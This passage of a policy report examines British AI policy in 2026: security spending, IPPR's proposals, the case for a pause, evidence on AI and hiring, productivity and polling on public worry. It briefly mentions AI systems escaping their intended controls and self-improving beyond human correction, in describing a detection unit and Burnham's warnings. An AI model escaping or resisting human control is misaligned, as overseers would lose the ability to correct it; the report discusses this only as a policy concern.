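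Narayan sounded more worried at Imperial College London on 12 October, and he came closer to IPPR's language than Kendall had. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said of technological change that the state "has a responsibility to ensure that its benefits are shared", and promised that the government would never leave working people to bear the cost.

Narayan's historical example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because nobody could enforce them. The government then appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, a view very close to the Tony Blair Institute's. The example is weaker as an argument for sharing gains, because the inspectors were there to protect children from harm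 and did nothing to give mill workers a share of the profits.

The new chancellor, John Healey, set out his AI spending on 24 October, four days before the budget. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), he said that he shared working people's concerns and wanted an approach "that doesn’t leave workers behind". The main security measures were:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.
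- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute.
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- £60 million for AI-powered defences against cyber-attacks.

The budget added £40 million for a unit to detect AI systems that escape their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in places such as hospitals and schools. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the whole AI package at more than £700 million. The six security items come to £479 million, roughly two-thirds of the total.

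For jobs, HM Treasury announced £10 million a year to study how AI will change work and how Britain should prepare. At that rate, it would take twelve years to match what Healey gave the AI Security Institute in one announcement. The research could still be valuable because the forecasts vary so widely. But the money does not fund support for workers, which both IPPR and the Tony Blair Institute had asked the government to start designing before the evidence was complete.

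By the end of November, safety had become Burnham's main message on AI. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. This is "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. The danger is that people would stop understanding the systems and could lose the ability to correct them. Burnham set up an AI Cabinet Committee, with himself in the chair, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explained his plan for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Britain will seek it in 2027, when it leads the G20 group of large economies. Burnham wants the compact to establish four guardrails:

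- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The guardrails are still a proposal. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models, but this is much weaker than the binding rules Labour promised in 2024. The compact would also need agreement between two rivals, the United States and China, since both are in the G20. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes that the Manchester summit is not until November 2027 and thinks the timetable could change dramatically before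 then.

Burnham was speaking just after a cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits and state pensions. Investigators had not finished, but he said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI. Two days later, Barker reports, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks. Powell and Jung had predicted that AI's harms would reach the public before its benefits, and the attack looks like an example.

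### How far ministers have followed IPPR

Ministers have done something in each of IPPR's four policy areas, though not necessarily because of IPPR.

| IPPR's policy area | Government measures | How close they come |
|---|---|---|
| Steer AI towards public uses | The AI Taskforce and the £100 million competition for public services | Fairly close |
| Prepare sectors to use AI | £200 million for adoption, work on technical standards, and a consultation on liability for cyber breaches | Partly |
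| Rebalance power in the industry | The AI Hardware Plan and investment in British AI companies | Half of it: more competitors, but no new limits on dominant firms |
| Share the gains | £10 million a year to study AI and jobs, and local funding near a data centre | Not very close |

The public-services competition is closest to what Powell and Jung had in mind, because it starts from problems the public has and invites companies to solve them. They would still want engineers to work alongside nurses and teachers, and contracts to pay suppliers for results.

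Koopman reports that ministers will consult in 2027 on who should be liable when a cyber-attack succeeds. This is much narrower than IPPR's call for clear rules on harm that AI itself causes.

On competition, the government is paying for new British companies and chips, but this does little to restrain the firms that already dominate.

Ministers and IPPR differ most over how to share the gains. When ministers talk about sharing, they usually mean between places. HM Treasury wants people to feel the benefits "in every postcode" and is paying for chip design in Edinburgh and a centre to develop AI talent in Manchester. IPPR is more concerned with sharing between owners and everyone else. A new laboratory in Edinburgh helps its staff and nearby businesses, but a bus driver across the city may gain nothing from it.

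One older measure comes a little closer. About a year after the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government made Lanarkshire in Scotland an AI Growth Zone, an area it has chosen for data centres. The project is due to attract £8.2 billion of private investment, and the local community was promised a further £540 million over 15 years in a statement to the UK Parliament. That is £36 million a year for training, children's coding clubs, charities and food banks. Local people get something definite without having to wait for a start-up to succeed, but the arrangement is local and gives them no stake in the companies.

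### The case for slowing down

Few of these measures would satisfy people who want less AI, or want it later. Some want developers to stop training more powerful models, some want a halt to new data centres, and many authors want to stop AI companies using their books without permission. IPPR, Kendall and the Tony Blair Institute all describe these opponents from the outside and reject a general halt, so they may well understate the case for one.

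Supporters of a pause on the most advanced AI argue that developers cannot be sure of controlling their most capable systems, which are improving faster than the methods for checking them. They say a mistake with a powerful enough system could be impossible to undo, so developers should stop until safety research has caught up.

People who don't want a pause now accept much of this. Powell and Jung write that "we cannot with certainty ensure that the latest AI models can be made safe". According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham fears that AI could improve itself in ways "we can’t fully understand or guarantee we could control". In April a minister could treat the pause campaigners as enemies of progress, but by November the prime minister was describing a similar danger and the disagreement was mostly about how to respond.

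The main objection to a pause is that it would not work. The Tony Blair Institute argues that frontier development will continue whatever any single country does, and Kendall made a similar point when she warned of leaving AI to other nations. The objection is strong against Britain pausing alone. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so Britain would lose some of its industry without preventing dangerous systems from being built.

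That objection is much weaker against a pause that the leading countries agreed together. Burnham's compact already assumes that governments can reach some agreement about frontier AI. A pause would be harder to negotiate than his guardrails, because letting experts inspect a country's developers gives up little, while a country that stops training new models could fall behind a rival that cheats. Few governments would take that risk without a reliable way to catch cheats. But these difficulties do not show that it would be wrong to try.

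A share of the profits would not satisfy people who want AI development to slow down. A public stake might even make things worse in their view, because it would give the government a financial reason to let the companies go faster.

Writers have a different complaint because it concerns something they believe has already happened to them. Powell and Jung mention a "resistance book" by 10,000 authors and a stalemate between the government and creative workers over copyright. If a public fund paid every citizen £50 a year, a novelist whose ten books had helped to train a model would get the same amount as a neighbour who had written nothing. A licence fee would fit the complaint better because it pays the person whose work the company used, but it would not satisfy an author who wants the right to refuse that use.

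Publishers have a similar problem. Powell and Jung report that publishers' traffic collapsed after Google added AI to its search engine. Because the losses fall on particular newspapers and websites, a payment to the whole population would hardly offset them.

People who oppose data centres object that the burdens are local while most of the benefits go elsewhere. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has published a guide for European communities that want to resist data centres, which Powell and Jung cite as a sign of growing opposition. A national dividend would pay people living next to a site no more than people hundreds of miles away. Lanarkshire's community money is better targeted, but food banks and coding clubs don't help someone worried about the electricity supply. A data centre that used less power at busy times, which both IPPR and the Tony Blair Institute support, might do more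 to win that person over.

The Tony Blair Institute is too quick to treat every restriction on data centres as panic. Its European example is Dublin, where worries about energy capacity and cost led to a pause of several years on new grid connections. If the grid had no room, turning away very large new customers was ordinary planning. Politicians would be wrong to use such a pause to settle a general argument about AI, but a local limit with a clear reason and an end date is much more modest than a national ban.

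### Markets and ordinary taxes

The government could also leave investment to private companies and collect the public's share through existing taxes. Reeves rejected the first part of this idea in her March announcement. If Britain left AI "to the market alone", she argued, "a super-wealthy few" would decide who took the risks and who got the rewards.

Powell and Jung are less dismissive of markets. They think businesses can mostly be relied on to keep AI advancing and will eventually fill some of the gaps in useful products. They want the state to step in where a product would do a lot of good but earn little money, such as one that helps prevent illness.

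Taxes could raise a great deal without a new fund. According to Koopman, the Treasury thinks AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth over the next decade, based on estimates from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. If people worked the same hours, the economy would be about 4 to 14 per cent larger after ten years than it would be without AI. Tax revenue would normally rise roughly in line, and the government could spend the extra money on services or use it to cut taxes.

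But this depends on the gains appearing as income that Britain can tax. The Tony Blair Institute expects income-tax revenue to fall if AI puts people out of work, and Powell points out that the companies likely to profit most are mostly outside Britain's tax base. Higher output would then bring the Treasury much less than those percentages suggest.

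## Who has gained and lost from AI in Britain so far

Powell and Jung write that earlier periods of rapid technological change concentrated the gains among a few, and IPPR's case for intervening rests on their prediction that AI will do the same on a larger scale unless governments steer it. Their plans for jobs also assume that AI could remove work faster than the economy replaces it, though they do not forecast that it will.

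British hiring has fallen, most of all in the kinds of office work that AI does well. But interest rates, payroll taxes and working habits also changed in the same few years, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

### The fall in hiring

Britain's jobs market was weak in the spring of 2026. Pound Sterling Live reported Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures showing 74,000 fewer employees on payrolls than a year earlier and unemployment of 4.9 per cent. Vacancies had dropped to 711,000, the lowest since 2021. Employers were mostly cutting back by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff.

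To look for AI's part in this, economists rank occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Bookkeeping ranks high and care work ranks low. If AI is replacing people, job adverts for bookkeepers should fall faster than those for care workers.

Two Bank of England staff, writing on its blog in a personal capacity, found that job adverts had fallen most in the occupations most exposed to AI. Egan (2026), in *Generative AI*, sorted British occupations into five groups by exposure. New online adverts in the most exposed group had fallen by almost 40 per cent since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed. Schlicht (2026), in *Canaries in the column?*, combined several exposure rankings, adapted them to the British workforce and split occupations into three groups. Adverts fell by 15 per cent in the most exposed group, 10 per cent in the middle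 and 6 per cent in the least exposed. The largest falls were in customer service (23 per cent) and administration (22 per cent). Schlicht's percentages are smaller largely because she used year-on-year changes, while Egan measured the whole drop from the 2022 peak.

LinkedIn's data on entry-level jobs look similar. According to the UK government's *Entry-level hiring in the UK*, written with LinkedIn, 30 of 38 entry-level occupations were shrinking in April 2026. Hiring of junior accountants was down 29 per cent and of junior software engineers 27 per cent, while sales jobs grew. However, the fuller version, *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK*, adds that employers were hiring fewer people at every level of seniority in the worst-hit roles. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, senior hiring should have held up better.

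Surveys of employers differ widely on AI's effect on jobs. Egan cites an official survey in which only 4 per cent of firms using AI had cut their workforce because of it. Since 23 per cent of firms used AI, that is about one in a hundred of all firms. But Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis* describes a survey of 1,001 business leaders in which 43 per cent said AI or automation had reduced the number of entry-level roles they offered, rising to 60 per cent of large employers. Both surveys could be right, because a firm that takes on two trainees instead of five has not necessarily cut its workforce, and the second survey also counted older kinds of automation.

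Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers say AI cost them job* reports that 4 per cent of workers in research for IPPR, backed by the Trades Union Congress, said they had lost a job because of AI. That would be well over a million people, which is hard to reconcile with the small fall in payrolls unless most of them quickly found other work. Workers may also be mistaken about why they lost their jobs.

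### Interest rates and weak demand

Interest rates began to rise before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Higher rates hit technology, finance and professional firms particularly hard, which employ many of the people most exposed to AI. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) makes this point, citing American research by the Yale Budget Lab. Schlicht adds that many British firms had hired too many people after the pandemic, then faced an energy shock and rising labour costs. She thinks it is too early to attribute the fall in hiring to AI with any confidence.

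Comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones controls for shocks that hit both equally, but not for those that hit programmers harder than care workers, as higher interest rates may have done. Egan and Schlicht both acknowledge that they have found a correlation, and neither tries to isolate AI's effect.

Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London used millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025 to compare British firms more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) reports that highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average, and junior positions by 5.8 per cent. Adverts for highly exposed occupations fell by 23.4 per cent.

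His later results are less alarming. In a December 2025 version, which the government's evidence review cites, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure (a typical step up the ranking) went with 3.9 per cent fewer adverts. Adverts returned to their original level after about 20 months. The 3.9 and 23.4 per cent figures use different units, so the effect may not have shrunk as much as it seems. But the recovery is hard to explain if AI caused the drop, because AI kept improving during those 20 months. A temporary drop looks more like a shock to demand, or employers pausing to see what the new tools could do.

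### Remote work

The most serious rival explanation is working from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior staff fell roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Beginners are harder to supervise and train remotely, so a firm that moves to remote work has a reason to prefer experienced people. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, so a researcher who looks only at AI will tend to blame it for the effects of both.

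When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI exposure alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall of 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in the junior share of hires. Once they included remote work, the fall linked to AI shrank to 0.4 to 0.5 points, and in many tests they could not distinguish it from zero. The effect of remote work hardly changed when they included AI.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found much the same in British adverts. They used ONS counts of new adverts for each occupation in each local area up to mid-2026, and compared occupations within the same broad group at the same time. This removes much of the effect of general economic weakness, such as a slump that hits all professional jobs equally. Ranking 30 places higher on a 100-place scale of AI exposure was still associated with about 8 per cent fewer new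 adverts after ChatGPT's release. But the decline had started before ChatGPT, and the link with AI disappeared once they accounted for which jobs people could do from home. Egan had quoted an earlier, more worrying result from the same team, that adverts in exposed occupations were 5.5 per cent below their previous trend.

This does not rule out AI as a cause. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent in occupations exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks affecting each firm as a whole. The result held when they excluded jobs that can be done remotely. TechFinitive's *AI isn’t helping NEETs find jobs* reports that the gap has since widened to 19 per cent, although the researchers still found no sign of widespread job losses across the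 American economy.

The evidence for remote work also has a weakness. Lambert and Schindler could see which employers had offered it, but for AI they had only an estimate of which jobs it might affect. An imprecise measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. They simulated this problem and concluded that the errors would have to be implausibly large to overturn their result. Still, exposure scores can be very rough. Henseke and colleagues had nine AI models rate the same British jobs, and the share rated highly exposed ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent. The models' rankings of the jobs were much more alike, and most studies use the rankings.

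The two explanations may be linked. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over more easily. In that case, remote work would have started the decline and AI could continue it.

### Young people, payroll tax and the minimum wage

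Young people have lost the most. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute, used tax records to measure youth employment in *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026) ("NEET" means not in education, employment or training). The share of 16- to 24-year-olds on a payroll fell from 54.9 per cent in December 2022 to 50.6 per cent in December 2025, nearly as large a fall as the one after the 2008 financial crisis.

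The IFS tested several explanations:

- **Weak demand.** Young people usually suffer first in a downturn. But the NEET rate was about 1 percentage point higher than adult unemployment would normally imply, and the regions where young people lost most work were not generally those where adults did. The IFS concludes that something besides the downturn is probably at work.
- **Payroll tax.** The government announced a rise in employers' National Insurance contributions in October 2024 and introduced it in April 2025. Youth employment had been falling since late 2022 and did not change course at either date. Employers are also largely exempt from the tax for workers under 21. It is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.
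- **The minimum wage.** The IFS compared regions where more young people earn close to the minimum with regions where fewer do. The data were too imprecise to settle whether the recent increases had cost many jobs, but its central estimates suggested that other causes were also involved.
- **AI.** If AI were destroying graduate jobs in particular, new graduates should have fared worse than other people leaving education. The gap between the two groups has not changed since 2022.

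The last test is useful but not decisive. AI could have hurt both groups, or pushed graduates into jobs that non-graduates would otherwise have taken. Tax records also do not show who has a degree, so the IFS had to use the Labour Force Survey. That survey included only about 450 young people who were NEET in late 2022, and fewer still had recently left education, so it could easily miss a moderate change.

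PwC's *Youth Employment Index 2025* found no significant link between AI adoption and youth unemployment overall, but young people in technology may be an exception. The index found that youth employment in information and communication had fallen by around a fifth in a year, while adult employment in the sector barely changed.

### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

AI's contribution to the fall in hiring is therefore disputed, and the claim that jobs will disappear faster than new ones arrive is a forecast. AI can take over tasks, but it can also make workers productive enough that their firm expands, create new kinds of work, or move jobs between industries. Egan points to growing demand for people who integrate AI into a company's work, and notes that most forecasters expect new jobs and higher productivity to make up for much of the loss. The danger is that new jobs may arrive too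 late to help the people who lost theirs, such as a call-centre worker laid off three years before a new industry starts hiring.

Reassuring evidence can also go out of date quickly. Danish researchers cited in the government's review linked people's actual use of AI to official records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, but they studied the first two years after ChatGPT's release. The review also reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete in fields such as coding has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks more than ten times as long after two years.

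### Productivity

If AI is making Britain richer, the gains should show up in productivity. One measure is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If a bakery bakes 2 per cent more bread with the same staff, hours and ovens, its total factor productivity has risen by 2 per cent. If it bakes more because it bought another oven, output per worker rises but total factor productivity may not.

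The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has cited research by Misch and others estimating that AI will add 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year to British total factor productivity in the medium term, a figure the Labour MP Liam Byrne quotes in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Over ten years, this would make the economy 1 to 5 per cent more productive than it would be without AI. The OECD's range starts at 0.4 percentage points a year, near the top of the IMF's, but it is for output per hour, which also rises when firms invest in more equipment. Bart van Ark of the University of Manchester expects AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 points to annual growth, according to Allwork.Space's *AI-driven efficiency gains offer hope for U.K.'s persistent productivity problem* (2025).

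These are all forecasts, and the official statistics are currently too poor to check them. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, reports that British output per hour grew by 3.5 per cent between 2019 and early 2026 using hours from the Labour Force Survey, but by 5.5 per cent using tax records. The difference is roughly 0.3 percentage points a year, as large as the middle of the IMF's range for AI.

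*Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (Batten, 2026), another post by a member of the Bank's staff, compares industries' contributions to annual productivity growth in 2010–19 and 2023–25. The contribution from computer programming and consultancy rose from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points. Industries that used more AI tended to improve their contributions more, but AI adoption accounted for only about a tenth of the differences between industries, and Batten stresses that this is a correlation. Finance uses a lot of AI but still lowered productivity.

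The gains on individual tasks are much bigger. The government's review lists experiments in which AI sped up writing by 59 per cent and software development by 56 per cent. But faster work does not automatically mean more output. The review warns that tasks in experiments are often clearer than those in a real workplace, and that firms may lose time at first while they reorganise and train staff. Even when programmers finish sooner, someone still has to check the code, decide whether the product is worth releasing and find people who want it. Workers in law or accountancy could also save hours every week while their customers notice very little.

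Low adoption also limits the gains. In the July 2025 official survey used in the government's review, 36 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees had adopted AI, compared with 23 per cent of those with 50 to 249 and 14 per cent of those with five to nine. Fewer than a third of employees in the adopting firms used it. Byrne cites evidence to a parliamentary committee that put adoption in late 2025 at about a quarter of all firms and 44 per cent of those with more than 250 employees. The Next Web (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms were using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, by June 2026. Because large firms are more likely to have adopted AI, they are better placed to take the early gains.

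### How the gains divide

If a law firm pays £20 a month for an AI tool that saves £500 worth of a solicitor's time, the developer receives £20, from which it has to cover its own costs. The remaining £480 could go to the firm's partners as profit, to the solicitor as higher pay or a shorter week, or to clients as lower fees. Who gets it depends largely on competition. The partners can keep most of the money if rival firms cannot get the tool, but if every firm can buy it, one will probably cut its fees to win business and the others will have to follow.

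**Firms that use AI** mostly say they are benefiting, with 56 per cent reporting higher productivity in a government survey. But these are the firms' own assessments, and the government's review found little robust evidence that firms using more AI are more productive overall. Even a real improvement might not raise profits for long if competitors make the same one.

**Workers** have gained less so far. Klein Teeselink found that average pay at highly exposed firms rose by more than £1,300, but this was because they employed fewer juniors, which raises the average even if nobody gets a pay rise. Advertised salaries in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.3 per cent. Henseke and colleagues, using Labour Force Survey data on about 280,000 employees, found that the pay advantage of highly exposed occupations over less exposed ones had shrunk by roughly 2 per cent since 2022. It was already shrinking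 before ChatGPT, so AI may not be responsible. In IPPR's research with the unions, more workers said that AI had made their jobs worse than said it had made them better. Powell and Jung also cite evidence that AI can make work more intense without raising pay.

AI is less clearly helping the rich pull ahead than IPPR's premise might suggest. Jobs exposed to AI tend to be well paid, so if AI holds down their wages, it could narrow the gap between an accountant and a care worker while widening the gap between both of them and shareholders.

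**Consumers** may have made the largest uncounted gains. Suppose a tenant uses a free chatbot to write a letter to a landlord that they would have paid a solicitor £150 to write. The tenant is better off by up to £150, but the solicitor loses a fee and measured national output may fall. Economists call the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay "consumer surplus". Profit figures leave it out, so they can make AI's gains look more concentrated than they are. But some of this surplus comes at someone else's expense. When Google's AI gives a reader a free answer, the reader saves a few minutes but the publisher whose article supplied it loses a visit. Free services may also become expensive once people depend on them.

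The gains from AI could become most concentrated among **developers and their suppliers**. A few companies already dominate AI chips and cloud computing, but a company can dominate a market while spending more than it earns. Investors are betting on large profits later. According to British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, American share prices already reflect an expected permanent productivity gain of 30.5 per cent for software engineers. If competition drives down the price of AI, users could end up with much of the money that shareholders expect.

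Most of the developers' profit almost certainly arises outside Britain, although there seems to be no reliable figure for the share. Batten divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications, and finds that British activity is mostly in cloud computing and applications. The leading chip designer and most of the leading model developers are American. Company accounts can mislead, because a multinational can sell a subscription in Leeds and record the profit in another country. British savers receive some of the profit through pension funds that own American shares, but people with small pensions or none get little. A public fund could share foreign profits more widely only by owning part of the companies that make them.

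Good evidence therefore supports IPPR's description of an industry that a few foreign companies dominate. Its expectation that those companies will keep most of the gains is a forecast, and the evidence that AI is already destroying British jobs on a large scale is contested. Better data from the AI Economics Institute, a government research body, may help resolve these questions. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), the institute received another £23 million in the budget to study AI's effects on jobs and living standards, including how they differ between regions, generations and social groups.

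## Whether a backlash is forming in Britain

People can turn against AI without waiting for economists to agree about what it has done to jobs. Powell and Jung think they have begun to. But "backlash" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next:

1. People worry about AI.
2. They think it important enough to affect their vote.
3. They organise against it.
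4. They, or their representatives, vote to restrict it.

IPPR's warning is mainly about the fourth, because votes and laws limit a government's options, but most of its British evidence is about the first.

### How worried people are

The most detailed recent survey is King’s College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). The polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 adults, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers between 16 and 29 April 2026. It happened to start on the day IPPR issued its warning. Among the 2,000 adults:

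- 24 per cent thought AI was positive for humanity, and 39 per cent disagreed.
- 41 per cent were afraid of it, and 48 per cent would rather avoid it.
- 57 per cent expected it to destroy far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment.
- 22 per cent expected jobs to disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest. Among students it was 34 per cent.
- 65 per cent expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7 per cent expected society to share them fairly.

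The university's summary also begins with the finding that seven in ten of the public worry about AI's economic impact. In the detailed results, that figure (69 per cent) is for workers, and the worry is specifically about job losses. The difference hardly matters here, since students (68 per cent) and employers (63 per cent) were about as worried.

The answers about who gains from AI are the most useful for IPPR. Even among employers, 58 per cent expected investors and large companies to take most of the benefit. Most people already think AI's gains will be unequal, so Powell and Jung do not need to persuade them.

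People were calmer about their own prospects. King's College London found that 55 per cent of workers were not worried about AI replacing them, while 38 per cent were, including 16 per cent who were very worried. Opinium found a similar gap on thinking skills, with 60 per cent believing AI had damaged other people's ability to think but only 27 per cent believing it had damaged their own. Someone who fears for the economy but feels secure at work has less reason to change their vote than someone who expects to lose their job. That feeling of security could change quickly if AI reached their own office. Graduates, who are more likely to vote, were more worried about their jobs than non-graduates (45 per cent against 34).

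Opinion did not look settled either. Between a quarter and a third of adults neither agreed nor disagreed with the general statements about AI. Women were much more negative than men, with 18 per cent calling AI positive for humanity, compared with 30 per cent of men. The two professors whose institutes ran the study also interpreted it differently. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, concluded that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI". Bobby Duffy, who directs its Policy Institute, thought people's instinct was to "move more carefully". Duffy's reading fits the results better, because 66 per cent wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

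The Tony Blair Institute found a similar mood, with 45 per cent of British adults seeing AI as a risk to society and 16 per cent as an opportunity. The other 39 per cent chose neither or didn't know. The institute's July commentary doesn't date this polling. The figures may come from the survey of 3,727 adults behind the institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), in which case the answers were a year old when the commentary quoted them.

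None of these figures shows whether worry is growing. King's College London plans to repeat its survey, but April's was the first. Other pollsters report a rise. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about the technology in 2026. In September Ipsos (2026) reported record British anxiety about technology, though this covers more than AI. Three in five Britons also say they are not fans of the AI giants, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026).

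YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns about privacy and trust. In the King's College London survey, more adults expected to use AI in future (43 per cent) than did not (26 per cent). This does not rule out a backlash. Millions of people kept using Facebook while they lost trust in it, and still wanted governments to regulate it. Some people also use AI because their employer expects them to, which could easily make them like it less.

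### The figure IPPR relies on

To show that worry is growing, Powell and Jung write that the British public "now" ranks AI among the top three risks. They report that it rose from tenth place in 2022 to third, chosen by 34 per cent, behind climate change (49 per cent) and war (48 per cent). They credit the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks.

The 34 per cent figure comes from a poll that the think tank commissioned from Public First, a research company. Public First surveyed 2,011 people online between 28 October and 5 November 2024 (Murphy, 2025, *New Polling for the Center for Long Term Resilience (CLTR)*), so the answers were more than 17 months old when IPPR published them. Using such old answers probably weakens IPPR's argument, since the newer polls suggest that people have become more worried.

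The tenth-place ranking is a more serious problem. A survey from late 2024 cannot show what people thought in 2022, so the earlier ranking must come from another source, which Powell and Jung do not name. They also describe the question in two ways, as asking about risks "in the world" and about risks "for humanity". These could produce quite different answers, since many people would call inflation a risk in the world but few would call it a risk for humanity.

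Two other surveys show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. The insurer AXA (2023) found that the British public ranked AI tenth among the risks of the next decade, but this was a year after IPPR's 2022 ranking, and AXA had combined AI with "big data". In AXA's previous survey, AI did not make the British top ten, according to Youtalk Insurance's *Geopolitical instability and energy risks rank in top 3 for first time* (2022). YouGov asked about the likeliest causes of human extinction in *Human extinction 2022* (2022), and AI came behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids, earthquakes and the death of bees. AI could have come tenth on that question. But if IPPR's 2022 ranking came from this survey, it compares a question about extinction with one that may have been about something broader.

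The results of similar questions show that wording makes a large difference. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) repeated the 2022 question. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked about extinction without offering a list of answers.

| Survey | Question | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2016 | Up to three likely causes of extinction, from a list | 5% |
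| YouGov, February 2022 | The same | 7% |
| YouGov, 2023 | The same | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities, summer 2024 | Causes of extinction, with no list | 9% |
| Murphy, late 2024 | Greatest risks, as Powell and Jung describe it | 34% |

The table's figures may vary because more people choose AI when they see it on a list, and more still when the question is not about extinction. That is a simpler explanation than fear of AI rising, halving and then almost quadrupling within about 18 months.

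The three YouGov results are the best evidence of a trend because the question stayed the same. AI's share more than doubled between February 2022 and 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release, and no other cause on the list rose. So Powell and Jung are right that worry has grown, even if they chose a poor statistic to prove it. However, most people think of AI's everyday effects before they think of extinction. When YouGov asked in 2023 what AI first made people think of, 52 per cent chose everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, and 17 per cent chose its apocalyptic potential.

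### Whether AI matters to voters

People can be very worried about AI and never vote on it, so pollsters also ask them to name the main issues facing the country, without mentioning AI. Ipsos does this every month and lets people answer in their own words. In its September results, *Immigration still seen as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026), 44 per cent named immigration as an important issue and 26 per cent called it the most important one. The headline also listed inflation and defence as concerns. A month earlier, *Immigration remains Britain's biggest issue* (2026) reported that concern about climate change and the environment had risen.

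In *The most important issues facing the country 2011-2026*, YouGov regularly asks people to pick up to three issues from a list. The limit makes it hard for a newer issue to register. A nurse who worries about AI every week might still pick health, the economy and immigration, and the poll would not record the worry about AI.

According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI's dangers, most people support strong rules for AI but rank the subject low against other issues. When an issue has such low salience, as pollsters call it, officials, companies and other insiders usually settle the policy, with much less pressure from voters.

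The clearest figures come from the United States. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

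It follows that only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Of the remaining 73 per cent, about one in 18 ranked AI highly (4 per cent of all voters). These ratios are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made people only slightly more likely to treat it as a priority. Widespread fear of AI therefore does not necessarily affect many votes. Perhaps the people who expected extinction did not quite mean it, or thought that no politician could do anything about it.

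Powell and Jung's own evidence about importance is also American. They cite research showing that AI rose in importance more than any other issue in the United States over the past year. AI could still rank low, however. If it went from 2 per cent to 6 while every other issue stood still, it would have risen the most but still matter to few voters.

These questions probably understate AI's influence a little, because people may describe concerns about AI as other issues. A graduate who blames AI for a year of rejected applications might name unemployment as the main issue, and someone angry about a data centre might name energy bills. If many people did start losing their jobs to AI, AI could change an election without ever coming near the top of an issues poll.

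IPPR also assumes that pressure will travel from the public to politicians. In Britain this autumn, much of it went from politicians to the public. Burnham's warning to MPs on 30 November put AI at the centre of national politics. He had expert support, since the AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). YouGov published its finding of growing worry after a series of such warnings. Ministers and experts may therefore be partly causing the anxiety that IPPR wants them to calm, though they could still be right to give the warnings.

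### Who has protested

The largest British street protest in the evidence is the March Against the Machines, which brought hundreds of people to London's technology district in February 2026. The Tony Blair Institute calls it one of the biggest anti-AI protests so far and notes that the same organisers attracted a few dozen people a year earlier.

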